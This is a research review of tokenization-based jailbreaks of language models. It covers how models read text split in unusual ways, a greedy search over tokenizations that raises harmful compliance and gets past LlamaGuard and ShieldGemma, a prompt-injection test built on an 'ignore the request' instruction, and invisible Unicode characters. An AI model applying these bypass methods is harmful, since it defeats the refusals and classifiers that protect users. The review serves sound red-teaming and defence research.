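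With noise as the embedding attack, the gap on Llama 3.1 is 56 points instead of 14. Repeated sampling can't explain the larger gap, because sampling 20 replies to the plain request succeeded only 8% of the time. The scoring was fairly generous, though, because a reply counted as a success if it supplied any part of the harmful material, even in a repeating loop.

The models in these two comparisons have at most about nine billion parameters. The size of the gap on the largest open-weight models is unknown.

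### Why the vectors can't simply be turned into tokens

The comparisons above usually change several things at once, including the target and the number of passes. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, came closer to isolating the effect of restricting the search to real tokens. His goal was harmless: to make a model answer English questions in German. He began with a steering vector, which pushes the model towards German when added to its internal activations. He then searched for a 20-position suffix that produced the same activations, once with tokens and once with free vectors. Both searches minimized the same loss, but the token search ran for 250 steps and the vector search for 150.

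| Model | Steering strength | Free vectors | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2 | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 70% | 97% |

In the last row, tokens did better because the free vectors often led to empty replies. Akar suspects that the stronger target drove the activations to values that the model couldn't turn into text. With only 30 questions per test, small differences are unreliable, but the free vectors' 44-point lead in the first row and 27-point deficit in the last are large. Free vectors can get closer to the attacker's target, but this helps only if reaching the target also produces the desired reply.

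An obvious way to turn a successful embedding attack into text is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. When Akar did this, the suffixes produced no German answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, had the same problem with a vector that keeps a model reasoning without end. Placed before 50 maths problems, the vector made a model based on Llama run to its 4,000-token limit every time, versus 2% of the time without it. The nearest real token had no such effect. They found that this token was often too far from the vector for the attack to work.

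The tokens nearest to PEO's vectors are those of the original request, so converting the vectors back to text would recover that request, which the model was trained to refuse.

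## Can a model still read text that has been split in an unfamiliar way?

Models can usually read text that has been split in an unfamiliar way, although how well depends on the model, the language and the split. This matters to an attacker because a model that can't follow the request won't give a useful answer, even if it doesn't refuse. Researchers have tested understanding mainly with harmless questions, which separates it from the question of why refusal fails on the same inputs.

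### Twenty benchmarks with split prompts

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further on example requests and replies, on 20 benchmarks in subjects such as school science, trivia and mathematics. They gave the models three versions of each question, one in its canonical tokenization, one split into single characters, and one split at random.

The random splits break canonical tokens into smaller ones. To make every way of splitting a token equally likely, the program counts the ways to finish the token after each possible first piece, then picks a first piece with probability proportional to its count. In the toy vocabulary, "cat" can begin with "c", which leaves two ways to finish ([at] or [a, t]), or with "ca" or "cat", which leave one each. The program picks "c" half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, so each of the four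 tokenizations has a 25% chance.

The table shows how much of its canonical performance each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Character-level splits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored best on ordinary prompts also kept the largest share of their performance. But on multiple-choice tests, these percentages can overstate how well a model reads the split text, because guessing earns points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, character-level splits cut OLMo's accuracy from 77.0% to 32.4%. OLMo kept 42% of its original accuracy, but guessing would score about 25%. Qwen's accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 83.8% on the same questions.

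An attacker wants a written answer, so AlpacaEval is more relevant than multiple-choice tests. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares two replies to the same open-ended instruction. If splitting the prompt made no difference, the judge would prefer the reply to the split prompt 50% of the time. With character-level splits, it preferred that reply 48.2% of the time for Qwen, 42.5% for Llama and 38.7% for OLMo.

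The models almost always replied in canonical tokens, even when the prompt was not canonical. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this helps with longer answers, because the model has more and more canonically tokenized text to work from as it writes. All three models did keep more of their performance on benchmarks with short written answers than on multiple-choice ones.

### Finer splits and worse splits

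Models generally perform worse as text is split into smaller pieces. Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to vary how many merges the tokenizer skipped, then grouped the prompts by how much longer they were, in tokens, than the canonical version. Performance tended to fall as the token sequences got longer.

Geh and colleagues found a similar decline in a small experiment that measured distance from the canonical tokenization. They defined distance as the number of tokens in the new sequence that the canonical one doesn't have in the same place. For "cat", [c, at] and [ca, t] are at distance 2, and [c, a, t] is at distance 3.

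They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions of similar length, ranging from "What is the capital of France?" to one about the number of bridges in the capital of the United Kingdom. At each distance from the canonical tokenization, they sampled 128 splits and checked whether Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B gave the correct answer a higher probability than the three wrong ones. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, with no sudden drop at small distances. Each question is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence for the general shape of the decline than for the accuracy at any one distance.

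Two splits at the same distance can still have very different effects. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split single-token words in two and examined what Llama 2-7B predicted next. After [ad, vanced], the predictions, such as "technology", were almost the same as after the intact word "advanced". After [advance, d], the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, [sh, own] worked, but after [show, n] the model continued towards "nights".

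The failed splits look more natural to a person, since they keep "advance" and "show" whole. They seem to fail because a lone "d" or "n" could begin many other words. Busigin and Pinter tested these words in isolation, and the rest of a sentence might make the intended word easier to identify.

### Tasks that improve

On some tasks, an unusual split gives the model a more useful representation of the text. Zheng and colleagues built four such tasks for Llama 3.1-8B, using character-level splits for the first three and regrouping the digits for the last.

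| Task | Canonical | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which lines up the thousands and millions of the two numbers in a problem. That change alone nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

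Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found occasional gains in programming too. They gave OLMo 2-7B the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, splitting each prompt in many different ways. The unusual splits made most problems harder on average, but the model solved some only when the prompt was split in an unusual way. The penalty varied between models, and Qwen3-8B's results barely changed.

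### Fluent replies come with instruction tuning

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, respond very differently to character-level prompts. Zheng and colleagues measured the share of words in replies that appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. For the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3, the share was at most 32%. One base model, asked for a recipe to serve to guests, began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". The reply later mentioned having guests at home, so the model had evidently decoded part of the request.

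Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that base and instruction-tuned models both recognize the words but treat the unusual splits as misspellings. The base model then imitates the misspelled style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the request is written.

One study tested whether Llama 3.1-8B could read 500 common words when they were split into characters. When asked to repeat each word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded on 90.8% of the split words and the instruction-tuned model on 92.0%. The study then paired a correctly spelled word split into characters with a real misspelling in canonical tokens, and asked the models which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, when guessing would give 50%.

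In further training runs on Llama 3.2-1B, Zheng and colleagues found that the format of the training data matters. After ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of the words in the model's replies to character-level prompts were on the list of common words. The model could still reply in ordinary words when they replaced the chat markers with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer". The share fell to 7% when they ran the instruction and reply together with nothing between them, and to 18% when they kept the chat markers but used two halves of an ordinary passage in place of the instruction and reply. The model apparently needs to learn that the reply is a separate turn with its own style.

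The ability to read split text begins to develop earlier, during pretraining. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2-7B a passage in randomly split tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, with a note that the two were identical. They then averaged −log p over the tokens of the second copy, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Including the split copy lowered this average from about 2.5 to about 0.06, which corresponds to raising the typical probability from 8% to 94%. The split copy was therefore almost as informative as a canonical one.

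Those figures come from the instruction-tuned model, but the benefit of seeing the split copy grew throughout pretraining. Success on HumanEval with split prompts also rose gradually during pretraining, then jumped with instruction tuning. Success with ordinary prompts jumped then too, so part of the jump on split prompts probably reflects the model getting better at answering requests in general.

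### How a model puts a word back together

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers and keeps a vector, called a hidden state, at each position. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention first brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models combine the pieces of ordinary multi-token words into a representation of the whole word, mainly in the early to middle layers. Its method could not decode 23% of those words from the hidden state at their last token. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a similar process, which they call word recovery, happens when the prompt is split into single characters.

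**Decoding the hidden states.** The first step is to check whether the original token can be found in the hidden states. Yang and colleagues compare each hidden state h with every row of the input embedding table W:

p = softmax(W h)

The product W h gives one similarity score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They keep the five most probable tokens at every position. If "c", "a" and "t" went in and "cat" is among the tokens that come out, the model has recovered "cat" at that layer. The recovery score of a layer is

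R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

where T is the set of distinct canonical tokens in the prompt and P contains every token that made the top five somewhere in that layer. If a prompt has 20 distinct canonical tokens and 11 of them appear in P, the score is 0.55.

This definition counts a token even if it appears in the wrong place in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues searched only the positions of the token's own characters, the scores fell slightly but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Random splits produced patterns similar to those from character-level splits. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, whose peak score was 0.86 for two-character tokens and 0.39 for tokens with five or more characters.

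**Removing the recovered direction.** Finding a word in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model uses it. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the part of each hidden state that points towards the recovered token:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here w is the token's vector in the output embedding table, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, and ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far h points along w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They made this change at the positions of the token's characters, in every layer from a chosen one to the last.

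Starting the removal in the early layers greatly reduced accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, while starting it late had little effect. This suggests that the model depends on the recovered words in its early layers and has already used them by the later ones. But starting early also edits more layers, so some of the damage may come from the editing itself. Yang and colleagues don't report removing an unrelated direction for comparison.

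**Masking attention within a word.** To test how the model combines characters into words, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same canonical token and left all other attention unchanged. Blocking this attention from the early layers onward substantially reduced accuracy, while blocking it only from later layers reduced accuracy much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered the recovery scores, which links word recovery to attention between characters in those layers.

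One example suggests that the masking damages the reading of a specific word rather than the whole model. When Yang and colleagues spelled out "What is the capital of France?" in single characters, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. Masking attention only among the letters of "France" lowered this to 18%, followed by "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still answered with cities, mostly capitals, but could no longer reliably identify the country in the question.

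Busigin and Pinter support this account with a more tightly controlled experiment. They took pairs of splits that share their last piece, such as [po, or], which Llama 2-7B reassembles well, and [err, or], which it doesn't. They then copied the output of one attention step at the last piece from the successful split into the failed one, and measured how far the final representation moved towards the successful word ("poor" in this example). In the second of the model's 32 layers, this closed 53% of the gap on average, compared with 8% when they copied from an unrelated word.

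In pairs that share their first piece, such as [fo, lder] and [fo, od], copying the attention output made almost no difference, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore seems to carry a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, where the feed-forward step combines the two into a word. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of work in all 12 models they tested. Words split into more pieces need more layers, but even six-piece words were mostly complete within the first seven layers of Llama 2-7B.

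### Recovery scores and robustness don't always match

Yang and colleagues' results on the four benchmarks suggest that word recovery doesn't fully explain why models can read split text, because models with higher recovery scores didn't consistently lose less accuracy.

| Model | Highest recovery score in any layer | Accuracy lost with character-level splits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
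| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, possibly because it recovered many of them too late. It recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later, when removing them no longer affected its answers. But timing can't explain Mistral-7B's loss of accuracy, since its recovery across the layers resembled Qwen's. On ARC-Easy, another set of mostly four-option science questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about what guessing would give.

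Recovery and robustness are more closely related within a family of models. Larger Qwen2.5 models recovered more words in the early layers, and the drop in their ARC-Easy scores shrank from 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Gemma 2's drop shrank from 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters to 3.5 with 9 billion.

The recovery score may also miss words that the model has recovered. It detects a word only if the hidden state resembles that word's input embedding, and a model could represent the word in another form. This might explain why Qwen answers so well with a score of about one half. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge a similar limitation in their measure, which compares the split word with the model's representation of the intact word.

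### Other languages

English results may overstate how well models cope in general. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the average loss as a percentage of performance on canonically tokenized text.

| Model | Random splits | Character-level splits |
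|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

For Llama 3.1-8B, the losses are about twice those that Zheng and colleagues found in English, although the tasks differ. Gemma lost the least from random splits, and Qwen lost the least from character-level ones. Larger models again did somewhat better. On grade-school mathematics, the loss from random splits was 21% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Qwen3-14B.

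The advantage of short written answers didn't hold across languages. On average, Llama and Qwen lost more on the two short-answer tasks than on the four multiple-choice ones. Gemma did too with random splits, but with character-level splits it lost more on multiple choice.

Ghosh and Jyothi report that models are more sensitive to how text is split in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. In English, models were also more likely to answer a question wrongly after a random split if it had more tokens per word. This effect was much weaker in Basque and Italian, so the number of pieces is probably only part of the explanation.

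Split prompts are also longer, which could itself cause errors. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the multilingual ARC questions with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) but fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. They conclude that length can't account for the whole loss. But the average loss across the listed languages was about 4% of canonical accuracy, compared with 9% to 24% for the three models with unrestricted random splits. Splits of nearly the same length may also change fewer tokens, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of unfamiliar splits.

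Some tokenizers already split certain languages so finely that there is hardly any room to split them further. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Tamil and Gujarati, out of the main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already divides them almost into single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 tokenizations under Qwen3's vocabulary, compared with about 10^60 under Gemma 3's. As a result, character-level splits lowered Qwen3's accuracy on the Gujarati questions by only 1.5 points, compared with 10 points for Gemma. An attacker would also have very few ways to re-split a Gujarati request to Qwen3.

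## How does an attacker search the tokenizations of a fixed string?

An attacker can start with one tokenization of a request, try many small changes to where it is split, keep the change that makes a compliant reply most probable, and repeat. Geh and colleagues presented this search at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. On Llama 3, it beat every other attack they tried. On Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, at least one other attack scored higher on each set of requests.

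### Counting the changed tokens

The search uses the distance from the previous section, which counts the tokens in one sequence that the other doesn't have in the same place. Geh and colleagues derive it from an edit distance in which inserting a token adds 1 and deleting one adds nothing, so replacing a token also adds 1.

The distance between two tokenizations depends on the direction, because deletions don't count. Going from [cat] to [c, at] takes two insertions, but going back takes only one. Geh and colleagues chose this definition for convenience. They know of no efficient way to sample tokenizations evenly at a chosen distance when every operation counts, and they suspect that none exists.

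The appendix also gives a shortcut that compares the positions of the cuts instead of the tokens, but it doesn't agree with the definition. For the step from [cat] to [c, at], the shortcut gives 0, while the definition gives 2. The sampling algorithm and the search both rely on counting insertions.

The largest possible distance is the length of the string, reached when every character is a separate token. Most tokenizations lie at about half that distance.

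Counting tokens is convenient but only weakly predicts how a model will respond to a split. *The Tokens Remember* tested how well two measures predict whether a randomly split factual prompt still produces the right answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, edit distance between the token sequences scored 0.53 to 0.67, depending on the model and dataset, while similarity between the model's hidden states for the two tokenizations scored 0.68 to 0.85.

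### A diagram of every split

A sentence has far too many tokenizations to list, but a multi-valued decision diagram can store them all compactly. It has a node for each position in the string and an arrow for each token that fits between two positions. With the toy vocabulary, "cat" has positions 0 to 3 and six arrows:

- c from 0 to 1, a from 1 to 2, and t from 2 to 3
- ca from 0 to 2, and at from 1 to 3
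- cat from 0 to 3

Each route from 0 to 3 corresponds to one tokenization. A program can count the routes from each position to the end and use those counts to draw every tokenization with equal probability, much as Zheng and colleagues did for their random splits.

To sample at an exact distance k from a reference tokenization, Geh and colleagues make k + 1 copies of the diagram, numbered from k down to 0. Each route starts in copy k. An arrow that belongs to the reference stays in the same copy, and any other arrow drops to the next one down. A route counts only if it reaches the end of the string in copy 0, having used exactly k tokens outside the reference.

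With [cat] as the reference and k = 2, the routes [c, at] and [ca, t] count because each drops from copy 2 to copy 1 to copy 0. The route [c, a, t] doesn't count because it would need a third drop, and [cat] doesn't count because it never leaves copy 2.

For a string of n characters, the number of arrows is at most proportional to n² times the vocabulary size. For 20 characters and Llama 3's vocabulary, that limit is about 51 million. In practice there are far fewer arrows, because few tokens fit at any position. When Geh and colleagues built the diagrams for the openings of 100 AdvBench requests, none had more than 1,600 arrows at 20 characters.

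### One step on a harmless word

As in GCG, the attacker chooses an opening for the reply and tries to make it as probable as possible. Here, though, the text of the request stays fixed and only its tokenization changes. On a poster about the work, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, in *Adversarial [Token,iza,tion]*, state a theorem that the yes-or-no version of this problem is NP-complete. An efficient exact method is therefore unlikely to exist, and the attack makes do with local improvements:

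v ← the u in Ne(v) with the highest p(r | q, u)

Here r is the desired opening, q is any text before the request, and Ne(v) is the neighbourhood of v, which contains every tokenization at distance 2 from v.

The poster uses the word "sloth", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into [s, loth]. Suppose the request is "Describe a sloth", the desired opening is "Sure, here is a description of a sloth", and only the last word may change. The pieces shown on the poster give four neighbours:

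- [s, l, oth]
- [s, lo, th]
- [sl, oth]
- [slot, h]

The program runs the model on each version and calculates the probability of the opening. If the four results were 2%, 1%, 3% and 6%, it would move to [slot, h]. The program could not test the split [sl, ot, h] in the first step because it has three tokens that [s, loth] lacks. But that split is a neighbour of [slot, h], since only "sl" and "ot" are new, so the program can test it in the next step.

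In a full request, the two new tokens can go in two different places, so the number of neighbours grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. This assumes that token length is limited, which is reasonable because Llama 3's longest token has 128 characters and most have fewer than ten.

Testing every neighbour would still take too long, so Geh and colleagues tested only 128, chosen at random, at each step. Unlike GCG, this search needs no gradients. They started from a random tokenization because starting from the canonical one gave worse results. Since most random tokenizations are about half the maximum distance from the canonical one, the search usually began with a heavily fragmented request.

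### Can the search reach every split?

Geh and colleagues state that a chain of neighbours connects any two tokenizations of a string. Their proof undoes merges until only single characters remain, then applies the merges that build the second tokenization. They count each step as a distance of 2. But merging two tokens takes only one insertion, and they define neighbours as tokenizations at a distance of exactly 2, so the merging steps do not lead to neighbours.

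The proposition fails for "cat" in the toy vocabulary. Each of the other three tokenizations is one insertion away from [c, a, t], and the neighbourhood excludes tokenizations at distance 1, so [c, a, t] has no neighbours and a search that reaches it can't continue. Including tokenizations at distance 1 would fix the proof and keep the quadratic bound. The flaw probably has little effect on real requests, because the search can merge tokens in two places at once and then split one of the merged tokens again.

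Even with this repair, the search might not find the best tokenization, because it moves to whichever neighbour looks best at each step, and a better tokenization may be reachable only through several worse ones. The poor results from canonical starting points suggest that this happens in practice.

### Random splits

Geh and colleagues first tried random splits, without any search, on a single request for malware to disrupt a financial institution. At each distance from the canonical tokenization, they sampled 16 splits and generated 32 replies to each. They tested Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion.

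The canonical tokenization tended to have the lowest StrongREJECT scores. As tokenizations got further from it, scores on Llama 3 rose and then fell, while scores on OLMo 2 seemed to keep rising. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually lost the meaning of the request and that OLMo 2 retained it better. This is plausible because OLMo 2 was the larger model, although OLMo 2-7B performed worst on split text among the three larger models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

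One request is too few to estimate how often random splits work. But the experiment separates the effect of the split from the effect of optimizing for a particular opening, whereas the search combines the two.

### The search against other attacks

The main test used three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). Besides GCG, Geh and colleagues tested AutoDAN, which evolves text to put before and after the request, and FFA, which puts the request into a fixed template such as a science-fiction story. They generated 32 replies to each attack prompt. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores.

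| Model | Requests | Canonical | GCG | AutoDAN | FFA | Tokenization search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | AdvBench | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3 | Malicious | 0.176 | 0.311 | 0.173 | 0.159 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3 | Masterkey | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | AdvBench | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.429 | 0.109 | 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 | Malicious | 0.042 | 0.385 | 0.336 | 0.127 | 0.104 |
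| Gemma 2 | Masterkey | 0.219 | 0.291 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | AdvBench | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.239 | 0.447 | 0.214 |
| OLMo 2 | Malicious | 0.036 | 0.070 | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.238 |
| OLMo 2 | Masterkey | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.360 | 0.438 | 0.370 |

The search scored higher than the canonical tokenization on all three models and all three sets of requests. It beat GCG on every set for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but on Gemma 2 it clearly lost to GCG on two sets and tied on the third. FFA was the strongest attack on OLMo 2 for every set, while AutoDAN or GCG scored highest on Gemma 2.

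GCG might have done better with more steps, since Geh and colleagues ran it for 100, compared with 500 in the original work by Zou and colleagues. Geh and colleagues' own search was also limited, because it tested only a sample of the neighbours. They didn't run an embedding attack, so we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the embedding gap the search recovers.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. On AdvBench requests, the search succeeded more often than GCG on Llama 3 (23.7% vs. 7.2%) and OLMo 2 (10.8% vs. 1.3%). It succeeded less often on Gemma 2 (6.1% vs. 20.1%), although the two methods' StrongREJECT scores there were close. Many of Gemma 2's replies to split requests were probably vague or incomplete.

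Reading ability alone doesn't predict where the attack will succeed. Gemma 2-2B has trouble reading finely split text, but so does Llama 3.2-3B, and the attack worked best on an even smaller Llama model. Replies can show signs of misreading even when the attack succeeds. In one reply to a request that mentioned "sensitive information", Llama 3 introduced an unrequested "Sentient AI engine".

All these figures are averages over the sampled replies. An attacker who generated many replies and kept the best would do better with any of the attacks, and the attacks might rank differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested other attacks and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of them.

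### Combining the search with other attacks

An attacker can use a tokenization found for a request inside another attack, because the text of the request stays the same. Geh and colleagues inserted the tokenizations they had found for the plain requests into the GCG, AutoDAN and FFA prompts without searching again. This raised the average StrongREJECT score in 24 of 27 cases.

The largest gains were on OLMo 2, where AutoDAN's score on AdvBench rose from 0.239 to 0.670. On Gemma 2, FFA's score on the same requests rose from 0.109 to 0.250, but AutoDAN's fell from 0.429 to 0.390.

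On Llama 3, all three combinations scored below the tokenization search alone. The best of them reached 0.113 on AdvBench, compared with 0.275 for the search. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks, so the added text made the model more likely to refuse. Alternatively, the tokenizations may have worked less well in prompts the search hadn't optimized them for. But that would affect the other two models as well, and on both of them every combination beat the search alone on AdvBench.

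### Safety classifiers

Many services use a second model to check whether a request is harmful. Geh and colleagues tested two such classifiers on the splits they had already optimized against the chat models. LlamaGuard shares Llama 3's tokenizer, and ShieldGemma shares Gemma 2's. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each classifier labelled safe.

| Classifier | Requests | Canonical | Tokenization search |
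|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | AdvBench | 3.3% | 16.2% |
| LlamaGuard | Malicious | 9.0% | 16.0% |
| LlamaGuard | Masterkey | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| ShieldGemma | Masterkey | 80.0% | 86.7% |

On AdvBench, LlamaGuard's misses rose from 17 to 84 out of 520 requests. ShieldGemma missed more than half of the requests even in their ordinary form, and splitting them raised its miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, so its high miss rates under attack mostly reflect a weak classifier.

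Unusual splits also leave fewer signs of an attack than added text does. Geh and colleagues applied each attack to 100 harmless questions and averaged the probability that LlamaGuard gave to "unsafe". The average was 0.02 for the plain questions and 0.03 after the tokenization search, but 0.57 with GCG and 0.95 with FFA. Apparently GCG's suffixes and FFA's templates raise the score even when the question is harmless.

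These results apply only when the classifier receives the attacker's token IDs instead of text. A working attack also has to get past both the classifier and the chat model with the same tokenization, but Geh and colleagues scored the two separately.

### Prompt injection

In the third test, a user asked for something harmless, such as an apple pie recipe, and an attacker added an instruction to ignore the request and print an offensive phrase. The search changed only the tokenization of the attacker's instruction, so the user's request always kept its canonical tokenization.

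Geh and colleagues combined 11 requests, 8 versions of the instruction and 5 phrases, for 440 combinations, and generated 64 replies to each. One request appears twice in their list, so only 400 of the combinations are distinct. The search consistently raised the success rate on all three models compared with the same instruction in canonical tokens. In slides for a talk, Geh and colleagues give the increase as 65%, but don't say whether this is relative or in percentage points.

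A reply counted as a success if it contained the exact phrase and none of a list of refusal words. This missed some successes because the models often misspelled or censored the phrase. The list also included "sorry" and "apologize", which could easily appear in a normal reply to one of the harmless requests, which asked for an email to a teacher requesting more time on an assignment.

The attacker must be able to add token IDs to another person's prompt after the tokenizer has run, so hiding instructions in a web page or document would not work.

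### Why would a model understand a request but fail to refuse it?

Geh and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a difference between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text in many languages, with typos and odd spacing, so the model learns to map many splits to the same meaning. Safety training uses far less text, most of it clean and in one language, so the model learns to refuse mainly when a request has the canonical split. In their talk, they said they didn't yet know why meaning carries over to unfamiliar splits, but suspected misspellings in the training data.

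Zheng and colleagues' results support the first part of this explanation. Base models recognized split words about as well as instruction-tuned models did.

The second part is harder to reconcile with their findings. Fluent replies to split prompts come from instruction tuning, which is also a late stage of training on relatively little canonical text. When Zheng and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, much of the improvement appeared after the first round of instruction tuning. Late training on canonical tokens can therefore change how a model responds to other splits.

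The two findings are compatible if some behaviours carry over to unusual tokenizations more easily than others. A model can learn to answer every request fluently regardless of its content, but to refuse one, it has to recognize that the request is harmful. It may have learned to do so from cues that are weaker when the words are split into unfamiliar tokens. Nobody has tested this directly, but two experiments on other behaviours are relevant.

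*The Tokens Remember* examined methods for changing or deleting a single fact in a trained model. These methods adjust a small part of the model using the canonical tokenization of a prompt. The paper then tested 30 random splits of each prompt. Across five models and six methods, 38.6% of the splits still produced the old answer. In one test on Llama 3, the share of splits that gave the old answer fell from 70.1% before the change to 43.8% afterwards. Another 26.5% then gave neither answer and about 30% gave the new one, so the change carried over only partly to unfamiliar splits.

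Ordinary fine-tuning suppressed the old answers on more of the splits than the narrow edits did, but it disturbed related facts about five times as much. Safety training is closer to fine-tuning than to these edits, so it probably carries over to other splits better than the 38.6% figure suggests.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested the role of training data more directly. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, using either canonical tokens or randomly varied splits. They then adapted the greedy search to make a wrong answer more probable than the right one.

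| Splits used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on canonical prompts | Accuracy on random splits | Accuracy under the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | 64.2% | 6.1% |
| Randomly varied | about 94–96% | 89–98% | 69.6% |

The range in the second row covers three amounts of random splitting. Both kinds of fine-tuning started from the same model, so the splits in the training data account for the difference. This supports the view that training on canonical text alone leaves a weakness. It also suggests that later training can repair much of it, whereas Geh and colleagues thought that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining. Random splits lowered the accuracy of the model trained on canonical text by about 30 points, while the search lowered it by 88.

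Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar benefit for reading. Fine-tuning on varied splits of English text improved performance on split text in other languages too.

None of these experiments measured refusal. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same safety training, one with canonical tokenizations and the other with varied ones, and compare how often each copy refuses requests with non-canonical tokenizations.

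In the main results, the attack probably also works by changing how the reply begins. The search selects splits that make an agreeable opening more likely, and Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. A split could succeed this way even if the model still recognized the request as harmful. The random splits were not chosen for their effect on the opening, so they provide the best evidence that unfamiliar tokens weaken refusal by themselves, but they cover only one request.

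### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the jailbreak tests on a newer or larger model. Steger and colleagues reused the search for their questions about letters, and *The Tokens Remember* used random splits to recover facts from models with up to 13 billion parameters. Ghosh and Jyothi tested newer models, but only on how well the models read split text. They noted in July 2026 that the attack had been demonstrated only in English.

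Their results don't settle whether newer models are easier or harder to attack. A model that reads split text well can give an attacker a more useful answer, but it may also be better at recognizing that the request is harmful.

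## What do invisible and look-alike characters add?

Invisible and look-alike characters let someone who has access only to a text box send unusual tokens in a prompt that looks normal on screen. Their success depends heavily on whether the attacker searches for the right characters. In the strongest published test, long invisible suffixes found by a search drew harmful replies to 80–100% of requests, depending on the model. In the best-controlled test, characters added without a search did little to weaken refusal, although such characters can mislead classifiers.

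### From code points to byte tokens

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. People write code points in base 16 with the prefix "U+". The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is U+0430.

For a four-byte character, UTF-8 writes the code point as 21 binary digits, splits them into groups of 3, 6, 6 and 6, and puts a fixed marker in front of each group. The digits of the invisible character U+E0121 are 011 100000 000100 100001. The first group gets the marker 11110 and the others get 10, which makes the bytes 243, 160, 132 and 161.

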